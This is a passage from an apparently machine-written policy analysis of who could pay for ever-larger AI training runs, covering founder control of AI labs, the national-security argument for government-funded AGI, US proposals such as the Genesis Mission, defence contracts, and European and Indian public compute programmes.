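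Suppose a lab's customers spend only $75 billion. Serving them takes $25 billion of the lab's $100 billion of compute, which leaves $75 billion for training. The lab loses $25 billion, but it can train on 50% more compute than it had planned. Disappointing revenue might therefore speed up training at first, without anyone deciding to fund AGI out of conviction. Anthropic's long-term compute contracts could have this effect.

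The effect wouldn't last. Amodei says labs serve customers, instead of putting everything into training, because a lab without revenue could not raise money or buy the next year's compute. To continue past that point, a founder would need the power to commit the company to further losses and someone to finance them.

### Who controls the labs

Zuckerberg and Musk have the simplest arrangement, in which each holds a majority of the votes in his company through shares with extra voting rights and can choose directors who share his view of AI. Such dual-class structures have become common. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures showing that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

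Altman has no such voting control. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the company and appoints all of its directors. On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests. Altman's influence is informal but considerable. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, says that Altman selected the current board (Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*).

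Anthropic divides control between its founders and a trust. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board. The seven founders jointly own the single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the choice of the remaining directors. Neither the Trust's special stock nor the Class F share carries any right to profits. If most of the founders cannot agree how to vote the Class F share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The share disappears if fewer than three founders remain in the group for 90 days. Other employees receive a separate class of stock, which carries a vote only on limited matters.

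Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people the company affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Fried and Reiter note that the charter does not specify how to strike that balance. The board could probably defend either an unprofitable training run or a refusal to train as part of the mission.

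Founder control also lets founders decide to risk a loss while bearing only a small part of it. Each of Anthropic's seven founders owns about 240 million ordinary shares, and together they own roughly 10% of the company. If Anthropic lost $60 billion on a training run, their part of the loss would be about $6 billion, or $1.2 billion once they had given away 80% of their shares. They would still have 50.1% of the vote after giving those shares away. Under the R + S rule, the founders would then compare what AGI is worth to them with 2% of the funding gap, while other shareholders bear the rest. They may still care about the share price, because the causes they give to will own much of the stock.

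### Mission guardians and what happened to them

Fried and Reiter study what they call self-appointed mission guardians, people who can sacrifice investors' profits for a company's mission and who answer only to themselves. They find only three companies that combined such guardians with profit-seeking investors in sharp conflict with the mission: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

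Unilever, a consumer-goods group, agreed to a board of this kind when it bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000. In 2021 the board announced that it would not renew the Israeli licensee's agreement because it objected to sales in the West Bank. The boycotts, lawsuits and share sales that followed cost Unilever billions of dollars in market value. Unilever then enabled the licensee to keep selling in Israel and the territories indefinitely. The board had harmed investors and brought about the opposite of what it wanted, a combination that Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

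They see the same pattern at OpenAI. In November 2023 its nonprofit board dismissed Altman, apparently in part because it thought he was commercialising AI too quickly. When an executive protested that the directors could not have a duty to let the company collapse, one director replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". But 700 of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within days Altman was back and most of the directors were leaving.

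Fried and Reiter are worried about investors, but their cases also bear on whether labs would scale at a loss. Directors who are free to ignore profit may not use that freedom to build bigger models. OpenAI's directors were prepared to give up investors' money to restrain the company. A lab whose directors put its mission first could even be glad to stop scaling once it became unprofitable. The cases cover only three companies, one of which sells ice cream, so nobody can say which outcome is more likely.

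When Fried and Reiter wrote in May 2026, a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could change the terms of the Trust and so remove the guardians. Fried and Reiter called this power a "kill switch" and expected the threat of it to keep the Trust's directors from doing anything investors strongly opposed. Mowshowitz read the company's prospectus, published in October, as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. If that is now the main way to overrule it, outside investors have lost much of their protection against a founder who wants to spend on the mission, because the founders would help decide whether to use that power.

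### What stops a determined founder

A founder with 50.1% of the vote can ignore the other shareholders but cannot force anyone to lend the company money. This limit matters less at Meta than at the specialist labs, because Meta can draw on its large advertising business. Zuckerberg pointed out that Meta's survival does not depend on AI, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have to keep raising money. He is therefore probably the founder best able to pay for a training run that nobody else believes in. But he becomes less free to do so as hyperscalers' capital spending outgrows their cash flow, because lenders then have to agree to cover the difference.

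New shareholders have a similar power. They cannot outvote the founder, but they can decline to buy, or pay less. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested in June that Anthropic's duty to the public might lead some investors to mark down its shares, but the company sold them above its proposed range, with the Class F share in place. Investors have generally done well under founder control. Lichtenberg reports that since 1980, technology companies with dual-class shares have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. But those investors expected the founders to make them money, and they might be much less comfortable with a founder who had announced that returns no longer mattered. Fried thinks that if OpenAI's structure kept it from getting a good price for its shares, the company might ask the state attorneys general who oversee the nonprofit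 to let it change the terms.

Staff may be the most immediate check, as OpenAI's board discovered. AI researchers can take their skills to a competitor, and many hold shares in their employer, which gives them a reason to favour expansion while the company is growing. If the company began losing money on purpose, its shares would lose value and rivals could outbid it for staff. Researchers who believed in the mission might stay anyway, and a very large training run would presumably attract some who wanted to work on it.

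A founder could also use personal wealth. At the $83 a share that investors paid in November, the stakes of Anthropic's seven founders were worth about $20 billion each, or $139 billion together. On paper, that would cover the $60 billion funding gap in the earlier example of a $100 billion run, but only a small part of the $940 billion gap for the trillion-dollar run. But nearly all of the founders' wealth is in Anthropic shares, most of which they have promised to other causes. If investors had concluded that larger models were no longer profitable, the shares would be worth far less, and seven founders trying to sell at once would push the price down further. Other founders whose fortunes consist largely of AI shares would also have the least to spend when private investors had stopped funding larger models.

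## The national-security case for funding AGI

Governments can tax and borrow against a whole economy, so they could keep paying for AI scaling much longer than any founder. The national-security argument for doing so runs as follows:

1. Labs can reach AGI by scaling up training.
2. AGI, or the superintelligence that soon follows it, gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to prevail over all rivals.
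3. A lead of months is enough.
4. A rival state will try to get there first.
5. Private firms will not pay for enough scaling, or not soon enough.
6. So the government should pay.

Only the claim about private firms makes public money necessary. If investors are already paying for AGI, a government that accepts the other claims on the list has good reason to guard the labs against spies, supervise them and restrict chip exports, but it does not have to buy the data centres.

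### The decisive-advantage argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the best-known version of this case in June 2024. *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay in his series *Situational Awareness*, starts with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, well dug in, with about as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, including guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and better tank sights.

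He then supposes that superintelligence amounts to billions of automated scientists, who compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten years of progress per year, a lead of two or three years would open the same gap that Iraq faced. He thinks such a gap would overcome even nuclear deterrence, because better sensors could find submarines, tiny drones could sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile that remained. His claim that the advantage would be "decisive" depends on these weapons, which nobody has built, since a rival that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons hasn't really lost.

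A lead of months would be decisive only under a further assumption. At the same rate, three months would be worth two and a half years of military technology, far less than the coalition had. Aschenbrenner assumes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Progress might then be so fast that AI went from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman in a few months, and the first vastly superhuman systems might disable an enemy's forces by hacking alone. If this doesn't happen and only a lead of years is decisive, money spent on gaining a few months may achieve very little.

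Aschenbrenner expects China to outbuild the United States and steal its algorithms. China can already make chips of the generation used to train GPT-4, though he estimates they cost two to three times as much for the same performance. He thinks power will be the main constraint on a trillion-dollar cluster, and in a decade China added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total.

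Scaling was the premise that drew the most doubt at first. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argued that the assumptions behind AGI by 2027 needed more scrutiny. Later that year, *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argued more specifically that under scaling laws, models get better at predicting text, which may make them more reliable without giving them brilliant insights. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a government would still need to know how much closer to AGI more compute can bring them.

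### Why private money might fall short

In "IV. The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that the state should take control of AGI development through a government project. He says that companies cannot protect their secrets from a determined foreign intelligence service, and that a chief executive should not command what may be the most powerful weapon in the world. He also argues that competing labs may race past the point where they can control their systems, and that only a government can lead an alliance or enforce a nonproliferation regime. He expects private AI to boom, with companies worth $10 trillion. He also forecasts that Congress will "appropriate trillions for chips and power", but gives little reason for this beyond the size of the sum.

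The same gap appears in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a memo to the president from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, written around the start of 2025. The memo recommends running several "moonshot" programmes in parallel, building an AGI cluster on a military base near Washington under a general, and creating an infrastructure bank to offer cheap loans, guarantees and equity. But it reports that private AI investment in the United States was almost nine times China's in 2023, which gives little reason to think that American firms are unwilling to pay.

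A second difficulty with the memo is that the think tank says several moonshots are affordable because AGI "is not a pure hardware game". If so, larger training runs may not be the best way to reach it, and a government could accept the case for AGI while funding smaller projects. Paying for scaling also makes sense only if AGI lies beyond the economic wall but within a government's budget.

The early premises are also in some tension with the claim about private firms. Evidence that convinces a government that AGI is close should convince investors too, and they would expect enormous profits. Officials might still believe in AGI after investors had stopped if they knew something secret about a rival's progress. Or AGI might bring military power without much profit, because competition between labs had pushed prices down.

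The government could also cause the shortfall by restricting a lab's sales for security reasons, which could make public money necessary even for a run that investors would have funded. Aschenbrenner expects civilian uses of superintelligence to flourish only after an initial period of danger, so a lab inside his project would have to wait for most of its customers. In the earlier example, a run costs $100 billion and would return $40 billion. If the government forbids the lab to sell the model, the return falls to zero and the funding gap grows from $60 billion to $100 billion. To justify filling that gap, a government that values being first at $10 trillion would need the run to raise its chance of being first by at least 1 percentage point, instead of 0.6.

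### Aschenbrenner's forecast so far

Aschenbrenner expected the government project to be under way by "late 26/27/28". In Situational Awareness, he describes the leading labs merging more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers moving to a secure site, and the partners building a trillion-dollar cluster in record time. He doubts this would be outright nationalisation, and imagines something closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. His precedent for this speed is the Covid pandemic, when Congress went from inattention to spending more than 10% of GDP within weeks.

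The security state has become more involved. In June 2026 the US government caused two of the most capable American models to go offline worldwide for 18 days (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). The same month President Trump told reporters he was open to a "partnership" with the AI companies, which Lichtenberg (2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*) interprets as partial government ownership. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with the vice president and the treasury secretary as members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

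The rest of Aschenbrenner's forecast has not happened. The labs still compete with one another, Anthropic raised its $81.3 billion from stock-market investors, and Congress has not appropriated trillions for chips and power. He also predicted that models would be trained on clusters costing more than $100 billion by 2027 or 2028, which fits the trend towards a $140 billion system in 2028. So far he has been more accurate about private spending and state control than about state spending. His forecast still has two years to run, and his comparison with Covid allows for a very sudden change.

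### Is it enough to be first?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks that states gain power mainly by spreading a technology through their economies, rather than by dominating a few new industries early, as the usual account holds. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, that many industries can use. *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024) summarises his view that broad adoption across many sectors drives long-run growth and determines which nations become leading powers. Ding draws on the histories of Britain, the United States, Germany and Japan, and he applies the theory to the United States and China in a Good Authority podcast, *Who will win the AI race?* (2025). He also thinks China spreads technology much less well than most people assume, according to ChinaTalk's *Tech and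 the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*. If he is right, a Chinese lab could reach AGI first without China gaining as much as Americans fear.

Aschenbrenner's example also gives Ding some support, because the coalition beat Iraq with weapons that it had already built in large numbers and that its troops knew how to use. Aschenbrenner also expects superintelligence to require replacing the entire American arsenal, which would take factories, materials and training.

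The best answer to Ding is that AGI may spread unusually fast. Earlier technologies took decades to spread partly because people had to learn new skills. A lab can run as many copies of a capable AI system as its chips allow, and the system might design the factories too. A cyberattack might not need wider adoption at all. But this answer depends on AI that is far more capable than a very good assistant. With anything less, a government probably gains more from using existing models than from funding the next one, and being first is probably worth less than the speeches imply.

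### Theft and imitation

A lead is worth less if the rival can steal it. *America's Superintelligence Project*, a 2025 report on securing such a project, says that all the American frontier labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party). Aschenbrenner broadly agrees, and thinks that anyone who stole a copy of an automated AI researcher could start their own intelligence explosion.

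Suppose a rival had a 50% chance of stealing the new model before the government had benefited from its lead. The run with a $60 billion funding gap would then have to raise the government's chance of being first by 1.2 percentage points, twice as much as before. It would have to raise that chance even more if the stolen model put the rival further ahead than it would otherwise have been.

Rivals can also imitate AI systems without stealing them. *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, contrasts the secluded laboratories of the Second World War with today's race, in which the mathematics and basic model designs are widely known. The remaining secrets are mostly refinements, such as the data, the optimisation methods and the finished weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

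The risk that a model could be stolen is an argument for better security, which is Aschenbrenner's main reason for wanting the state involved. Security costs much less than a trillion-dollar cluster. The risk of theft also gives a government some reason to prefer funding data centres to funding training runs. A thief can copy a model's weights but can run only as many copies as it has chips for, so a government with a lead in computing power would keep that lead even if the model were stolen.

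### The trouble with nuclear analogies

Much of the national-security case for funding AGI relies on a comparison with the atomic bomb. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) writes that people have compared AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution, contact with extraterrestrials and at least fifty other things, but that nuclear weapons have become the dominant comparison. She accepts part of it, since the head of an AI company can decide alone to release a dangerous model, much as an American president can decide alone to launch nuclear weapons. But a released model does its harm later and indirectly, when other people misuse it. Gibbons concludes that the US government needs space and time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, which is nearly the opposite of the lesson that people who want to race take from the Manhattan Project.

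In 2024, a congressional commission called for an AGI programme like the Manhattan Project. In response, Hyperdimensional asks whether AGI would be a weapon. No modern army can fight without electricity or computers, yet few people would propose a Manhattan Project for electricity. Many of the military uses the commission described, such as autonomous drones and target recognition, are also unlikely to need enormous general-purpose models.

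Tabarrok (2024), in *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, takes the same comparison further. He grants Aschenbrenner that AI spending will increase a hundredfold, that this will lead to AGI, and that AGI will be important to military competition, but he doubts that the state will take over. Steel, explosives and computing are all essential to armies, yet governments mostly buy them from private suppliers, because secrecy matters mainly in the last few steps of production. An enemy with plenty of electricity still cannot build a B-2 bomber without the blueprints and the engineers. If AGI is "intelligence on tap", which users have to combine with their own tools and secret information, the military can protect those additions and leave the model to a company.

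One reply is that the additions are the easy part. A few engineers can build software around a model in months, but the chips and data centre needed to train it cost tens of billions of dollars. Training is therefore more like uranium enrichment, the hard step in making a bomb, and a rival who stole the model would have most of what mattered. This is a serious argument for guarding the labs, but it doesn't show that the government has to finance them. Still, governments sometimes fund militarily important technology instead of just buying it. The internet began as a Pentagon-funded project, although it cost far less than the bomb and was much less secret.

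Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, argues that the Manhattan Project and the AI race differ most in who pays for them. The bomb was a government project, whereas private investors and borrowed money fund the AI race. He repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. Stopping the AI boom might, which gives a government another possible reason to rescue the labs, separate from competition with China.

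### What the people with budgets believe

Funding depends less on whether Aschenbrenner is right than on whether officials agree with him. American officials often talk as if they do. In February 2025, as Gibbons notes, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". One task force is named "Super Intelligence Force". But officials' orders are mostly about using AI.

The clearest example is the Department of War (2026) AI strategy, a memo of 9 January from Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was until recently called the Department of Defense. Hegseth describes a race to integrate AI into the armed forces, and tells his staff to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". His seven priority projects include drone swarms, battle-management agents, simulations, and access to commercial models for three million military and civilian staff.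 The public text does not mention AGI. Hegseth wants the military to use suppliers' newest models within 30 days of public release, by which time a rival might be using them too. He also mentions a classified annex, so outsiders cannot rule out a secret AGI project.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the annual defence law, required the Pentagon to set up a committee by April 2026 to plan for systems that "approach or achieve" AGI. The committee must also assess whether adversaries are pursuing AGI and estimate what money, people and infrastructure the Pentagon would need to adopt advanced AI. The original bill, U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), called it the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. Congress renamed it the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, but the change may matter little, since the committee's duties still mention AGI several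 times. The law requires a public report by 31 January 2027, which could show how seriously senior officers take the decisive-advantage argument. The law provides for planning but does not commit Congress to fund a training run.

China presents a similar contrast. The Special Competitive Studies Project counts at least two Chinese national programmes that openly aim to achieve AGI, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. It also cites Xi Jinping's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030, which dates from a 2017 plan. But the "AI Plus" guideline that China's State Council issued in August 2025 sets adoption targets of more than 70% use of new AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The two institutes are evidence of interest in AGI, but much weaker evidence that Beijing would pay for ever larger training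 runs at a loss.

Officials within the same government may also disagree. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that the new task force has to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". A few convinced officials can start a study or a small programme, but spending hundreds of billions of dollars would also take a majority in Congress.

### Buying applications and leaving the training to others

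A military that believes AI will transform war may still have good reasons not to pay for larger training runs. One is that it has not yet made full use of the models it can already buy. Annett and Giordano report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, thinks the department has historically under-deployed AI. If officers lack access to the data or cannot get permission to install the software, a better model will not solve either problem.

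Applications are also easier to defend in a budget. Hegseth wants monthly progress reports and a first demonstration to users within six months, and plans to fund systems largely according to their use and impact. A project to build AGI could go years without passing such a test. The military can also give an application things no company has, such as two decades of data from its own operations, but it has no obvious advantage in training a general model.

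Above all, the private sector is paying for AI development. The Department of War plans to invest substantially in access to compute, but also to "leverage the hundreds of billions in private sector capital investment" in AI. As long as commercial customers finance the next model, the department can buy it for a small fraction of what it cost to train.

That would stop working if private returns failed, because no newer model would arrive for a long time. The Pentagon could still spend years finding uses for the latest one, and might be content with that if Chinese labs had also stalled. It would have a much stronger reason to pay for new models if China kept training larger ones after American investors had stopped.

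## What governments have proposed and paid for directly

A government that wanted to pay for larger models would have to decide who builds them, who owns them and how much to keep secret. American advisers and former officials have proposed several arrangements, some of which would leave private investors to pay for the training runs. Actual public spending has gone mostly to using AI, and it is tiny compared with private capital spending.

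### Four proposals for the United States

In its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024), the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Congress would give the executive branch money for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the authority to sign multiyear contracts with them. Congress funds most programmes one year at a time, so without such contracts a company building a large data centre would depend on Congress renewing the funding each year.

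The Pentagon would also give AI development a "DX" rating, according to the news site MeriTalk. Suppliers have to fill DX-rated orders before any others, which could matter as much as money when chips and electrical transformers are scarce. But the commission gave no specific funding plans, according to Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China*. The commission also did not say who would own the finished models.

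Jeremie and Edouard Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists for *America's Superintelligence Project*. Most of those who worked in energy, defence and national security, including some government officials, doubted that the government could run a superintelligence project day to day. So the Harrises propose a partnership in which the labs do the technical work and the Department of Energy supervises them. Their plan is the most secretive of the four, and they blacked out parts of the report. The project would include new data centres designed for security from the start, as well as operations to disrupt Chinese AI projects.

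The Harrises also doubt that the government could pay for everything. They expected hyperscalers to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost 20% of federal discretionary spending, which Congress sets each year. The $720 billion that four companies are on course to spend in 2026 would equal well over 40% of the same budget. Under the Harrises' plan, investors would keep paying for more capable models in return for the profits from any model the project could sell securely, and perhaps tax breaks. The government would pay for security, oversight and research on controlling AI, which investors have little reason to fund.

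This might make AI development safer, but it would not sustain scaling after private returns had failed. If a trillion-dollar run will bring in $60 billion, a promise of the profits won't persuade anyone to pay for it. The Harrises mention that Congress could appropriate an unprecedented sum, but they think this would probably become politically realistic only after AI had shown abilities that obviously resembled weapons of mass destruction, when it would be too late to set up a reasonably secure project.

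Buchanan and Collins (2025), in *The AI Grand Bargain*, want the government to pay for even less. Both worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, and Buchanan now advises AI companies, including Anthropic. Under their bargain, the government would help AI companies get electricity, foreign researchers and protection from spies. The companies would pay for the new power plants, keep their models, and help the armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI.

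Buchanan and Collins also explain why the US government has not had to pay for scaling. Nuclear weapons and space flight had no immediate commercial uses, so the government funded them. AI companies found customers quickly, and capital markets now finance projects on a scale that would once have required a government. If AI's commercial success ended, frontier AI would look more like space flight, and the historical pattern would suggest that the government must either fund it or go without it.

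Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies that would carry out frontier training runs at highly secure facilities (*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, 2024). He estimates that a run in 2030 could use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4. Its data centre would draw 5 gigawatts and require hundreds of billions of dollars of cumulative investment, which almost no company could afford.

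The partners would start with a pilot project, increase their investment gradually if it went well, and later absorb other projects. Countries would join partly to get access to advanced chips. Belfield thinks a joint project could be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than one run by a single state or a technology company. The drawback is that institutions like this may take years or decades to build, he says. The allies would also have to agree on how to share the cost.

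| Proposal | Who pays | Who builds | Who controls the models | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission | Congress | Companies under contract | Left open | Left open |
| *America's Superintelligence Project* | Investors for capabilities, government for security and oversight | Labs, supervised by the Energy Department | The project, which sells what it safely can | Very high |
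| Buchanan and Collins | Companies and their investors | Companies | Companies | Commercial secrecy, with government help against spies |
| Belfield | Allied governments and companies | A joint project | The partners | High security at shared facilities |

Only the commission and Belfield offer a way to pay for a training run that investors have refused to fund. The commission's plan would be quicker because it needs approval from only one legislature and uses companies that already exist. It is also the vaguest about cost, and Congress has not funded it.

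### The Genesis Mission

The United States did create a programme with a different purpose, the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 to apply AI to scientific research. The White House (2025) gave the Energy Department 60 days to list at least 20 scientific and technological challenges. Within 270 days of the order, the department was to try to demonstrate a shared computing platform on one of them, "subject to available appropriations". As the Institute for Law & AI points out, an executive order cannot create new funding, so a larger programme would depend on Congress.

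Eight months later, the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) described commitments of that amount from more than 15 federal agencies. On the same day, the Energy Department announced 278 research projects. The $5 billion is not the budget for these projects, which belong to the Energy Department alone and were chosen under a call for applications worth $293 million. The largest will receive $60 million over three years for work on nuclear energy, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026).

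Smith (2026), in *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission*, reports that the National Science Foundation will spend $380 million on 20 automated laboratories and up to $100 million on datasets that AI can use. The Department of War expects to commit more than $200 million in fiscal 2026 and more than $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027, centred on a biosecurity project.

Not all of the $5 billion is new money for science. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee that the money would come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, and that total federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The American Institute of Physics found that an early group of Genesis awards seemed to combine new initiatives with programmes the Energy Department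 had already planned, some of which had been open to applicants since 2024.

Nearly all of the work applies AI to particular scientific problems. NASA will use AI to search more than 150 petabytes of data from telescopes and spacecraft. The Department of Veterans Affairs will combine its health records with the Energy Department's supercomputers to detect disease earlier. The nuclear weapons agency wants to design and certify components faster. Some projects train specialised models, for example on rare childhood cancers or the condition of roads and bridges, but the White House announcement contains no plan for a general-purpose model larger than those private labs are training.

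In October 2026 the Department of Energy announced 12 more Genesis Mission awards, worth $159 million in all (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). Officials now use "Super Intelligence" for what they called AI in July. The new awards include a simulation of a fusion device, a database of RNA structures and a system for managing geothermal reservoirs, so they don't count as government funding for superintelligence in the sense that Aschenbrenner meant.

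The department would also struggle to train a frontier model on its existing machines. *Genesis Mission*, a presentation from Idaho National Laboratory (Myshatyn, 2026), puts the combined speed of the department's supercomputers at more than 4 zettaFLOPs (4 billion trillion operations per second) and their power draw at about 230 megawatts. The speed figure counts low-precision operations, which chips perform much faster than the precise arithmetic that most scientific simulations need. The power figure is easier to compare, and it is under 5% of what Belfield expects one frontier data centre to need in 2030. The machines are also spread across different laboratories and used for other work.

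### Companies are also paying the government

Some of the money in Genesis flows from the AI industry to the state. In July 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million of support from partners, including compute, access to models and some direct funding. In October the White House announced a wider set of science initiatives, backed by more than $6 billion from companies, universities, philanthropists and federal agencies. Of this, eleven companies pledged $2.4 billion of AI tools and compute credits to the Genesis consortium, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD, $200 million from OpenAI, and $150 million each from Anthropic and Google (Edwards, 2026).

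These pledges probably cost the companies less than the headline values. A lab that gives away access to a finished model pays only for running it, and a researcher who learns to use the model may become a customer. Still, labs short of money would be unlikely to give away compute they could sell, so the pledges are consistent with the government wanting the labs' help and the labs not yet needing its money.

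If private investors withdrew, a later government might build on Genesis rather than start from nothing. The Energy Department now has agreements with the main AI companies and is learning to build a shared AI platform. The Harrises chose the same department to supervise a national project, partly because it already understands supercomputers, energy and nuclear secrets. The government would still need a new decision from Congress and a budget many times larger.

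### Defence contracts with the labs

Defence contracts pay labs directly, but in exchange for services. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. The combined maximum of $800 million is about 1.3% of the $60 billion funding gap in the earlier example. The labs would also use much of that money to serve the military.

The contracts matter more to the Pentagon's use of AI than to the labs' finances. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day, so its 2025 agreement is worth at most about one day's revenue. A contract of this size can give a lab prestige and experience with classified work, but it is too small to determine whether the lab trains its next model.

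Classified contracts could be larger than the public ones. But funding a frontier run would take tens of billions of dollars, and a company that publishes its accounts would find it hard to hide a payment that large. The accounts of a newly public company such as Anthropic may therefore give the earliest sign that a military customer has begun to support scaling.

### Buying shares and receiving them

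In June 2026, President Trump spoke of a "partnership" with the AI companies, which suggests the government could also pay by becoming a part-owner. Whether this funds a lab depends on how the government gets its shares.

Take a company worth $1.5 trillion, as Anthropic was when it sold shares in November:

- The government buys $75 billion of newly issued shares. The company receives $75 billion, more than enough to cover a $60 billion gap, and the government owns a little under 5%.
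- The government buys the same number of shares from existing investors. Those investors receive the money and the company gets nothing.
- The company donates 5% of its shares. The government receives an asset worth $75 billion on paper, and the company again gets nothing.

A donation might still affect scaling later. A government that owned part of a lab would lose money if the lab failed, so it might be more willing to rescue the lab. But the government could equally press the lab to pay dividends instead of spending on unprofitable training runs.

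A purchase of new shares can also bring in less new money than it seems to. In August 2025 the chip maker Intel agreed to issue new shares to the US government, giving it a stake of about 10%, in return for $8.9 billion. The money came from grants that the government had already awarded but not yet paid. The agreement made Intel more certain of receiving the money, but it did not add $8.9 billion to what Intel had been expecting.

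Even if a government buys shares with entirely new money, this is an awkward way to pay for a training run that will lose money, because the other shareholders bear part of the loss. Suppose investors have lost faith in AI and an AI company is worth only $300 billion. The government buys $60 billion of new shares, which gives it a sixth of the company. The company then spends $100 billion on a run that returns $40 billion. The government bears $10 billion of the $60 billion loss, and the other shareholders bear $50 billion. Those shareholders would have good reason to object, though founders with a majority of the votes could overrule them.

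To leave the other shareholders no worse off, the government would have to accept shares worth nothing, which amounts to a grant. Buying shares at a fair price helps when a company has a good project but cannot raise cash, as can happen in a panic, but it does not remove the loss from a bad project. A government that wants a loss-making run for strategic reasons therefore has to pay more than the shares are worth or persuade someone else to share the loss.

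### Europe and India

Other governments have been more willing than Washington to put public money into AI data centres, but their aim has been to reduce dependence on foreign companies. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", large computing centres where European researchers and companies could train models. The Commission originally planned four or five, each with about 100,000 advanced chips, and expected private investors to share the cost.

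One such gigafactory would have about as many chips as xAI's Colossus had in 2024. A frontier training system in 2026 has 400,000 to 500,000 chips. Five gigafactories together would have roughly that many, but operators could use them as one system only if they could connect the sites and reserve them all for a single training run. European governments are unlikely to want that, because they have promised the capacity to many users. The plan may help European companies train good models without extending the frontier.

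India has paid for model training more directly. In March 2024 its cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years. The mission gives start-ups and researchers cheap access to AI chips and supports models that work well in Indian languages. In 2025 it chose Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, to build an Indian model with government-supported compute. The mission pays for training without depending on a commercial return, but its five-year budget is about 5% of the cost of one frontier training system in 2026.

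In terms of the R + S rule, India and the European Union can place a high value on having their own models but expect little benefit from being first. A model somewhat behind the frontier can protect them against a foreign supplier that raises prices or cuts off access. Once they have such a model, the next tenfold increase in compute may add little to that protection. These governments might therefore keep funding AI after a commercial bust but let the largest training runs stop.

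### Direct public money beside private capex

The $5 billion of federal commitments to Genesis is about 0.7% of the $720 billion that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta are on course to invest in 2026. Adding the full value of the four defence contracts from 2025 raises the share to 0.8%.

This comparison understates the gap between public and private spending, because at least some of the Genesis money is for 2027, while the capex is for a single year. To replace a tenth of the four companies' capex, the government would have to spend $72 billion a year, more than fourteen times the whole Genesis commitment.

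## How much frontier AI major states could afford

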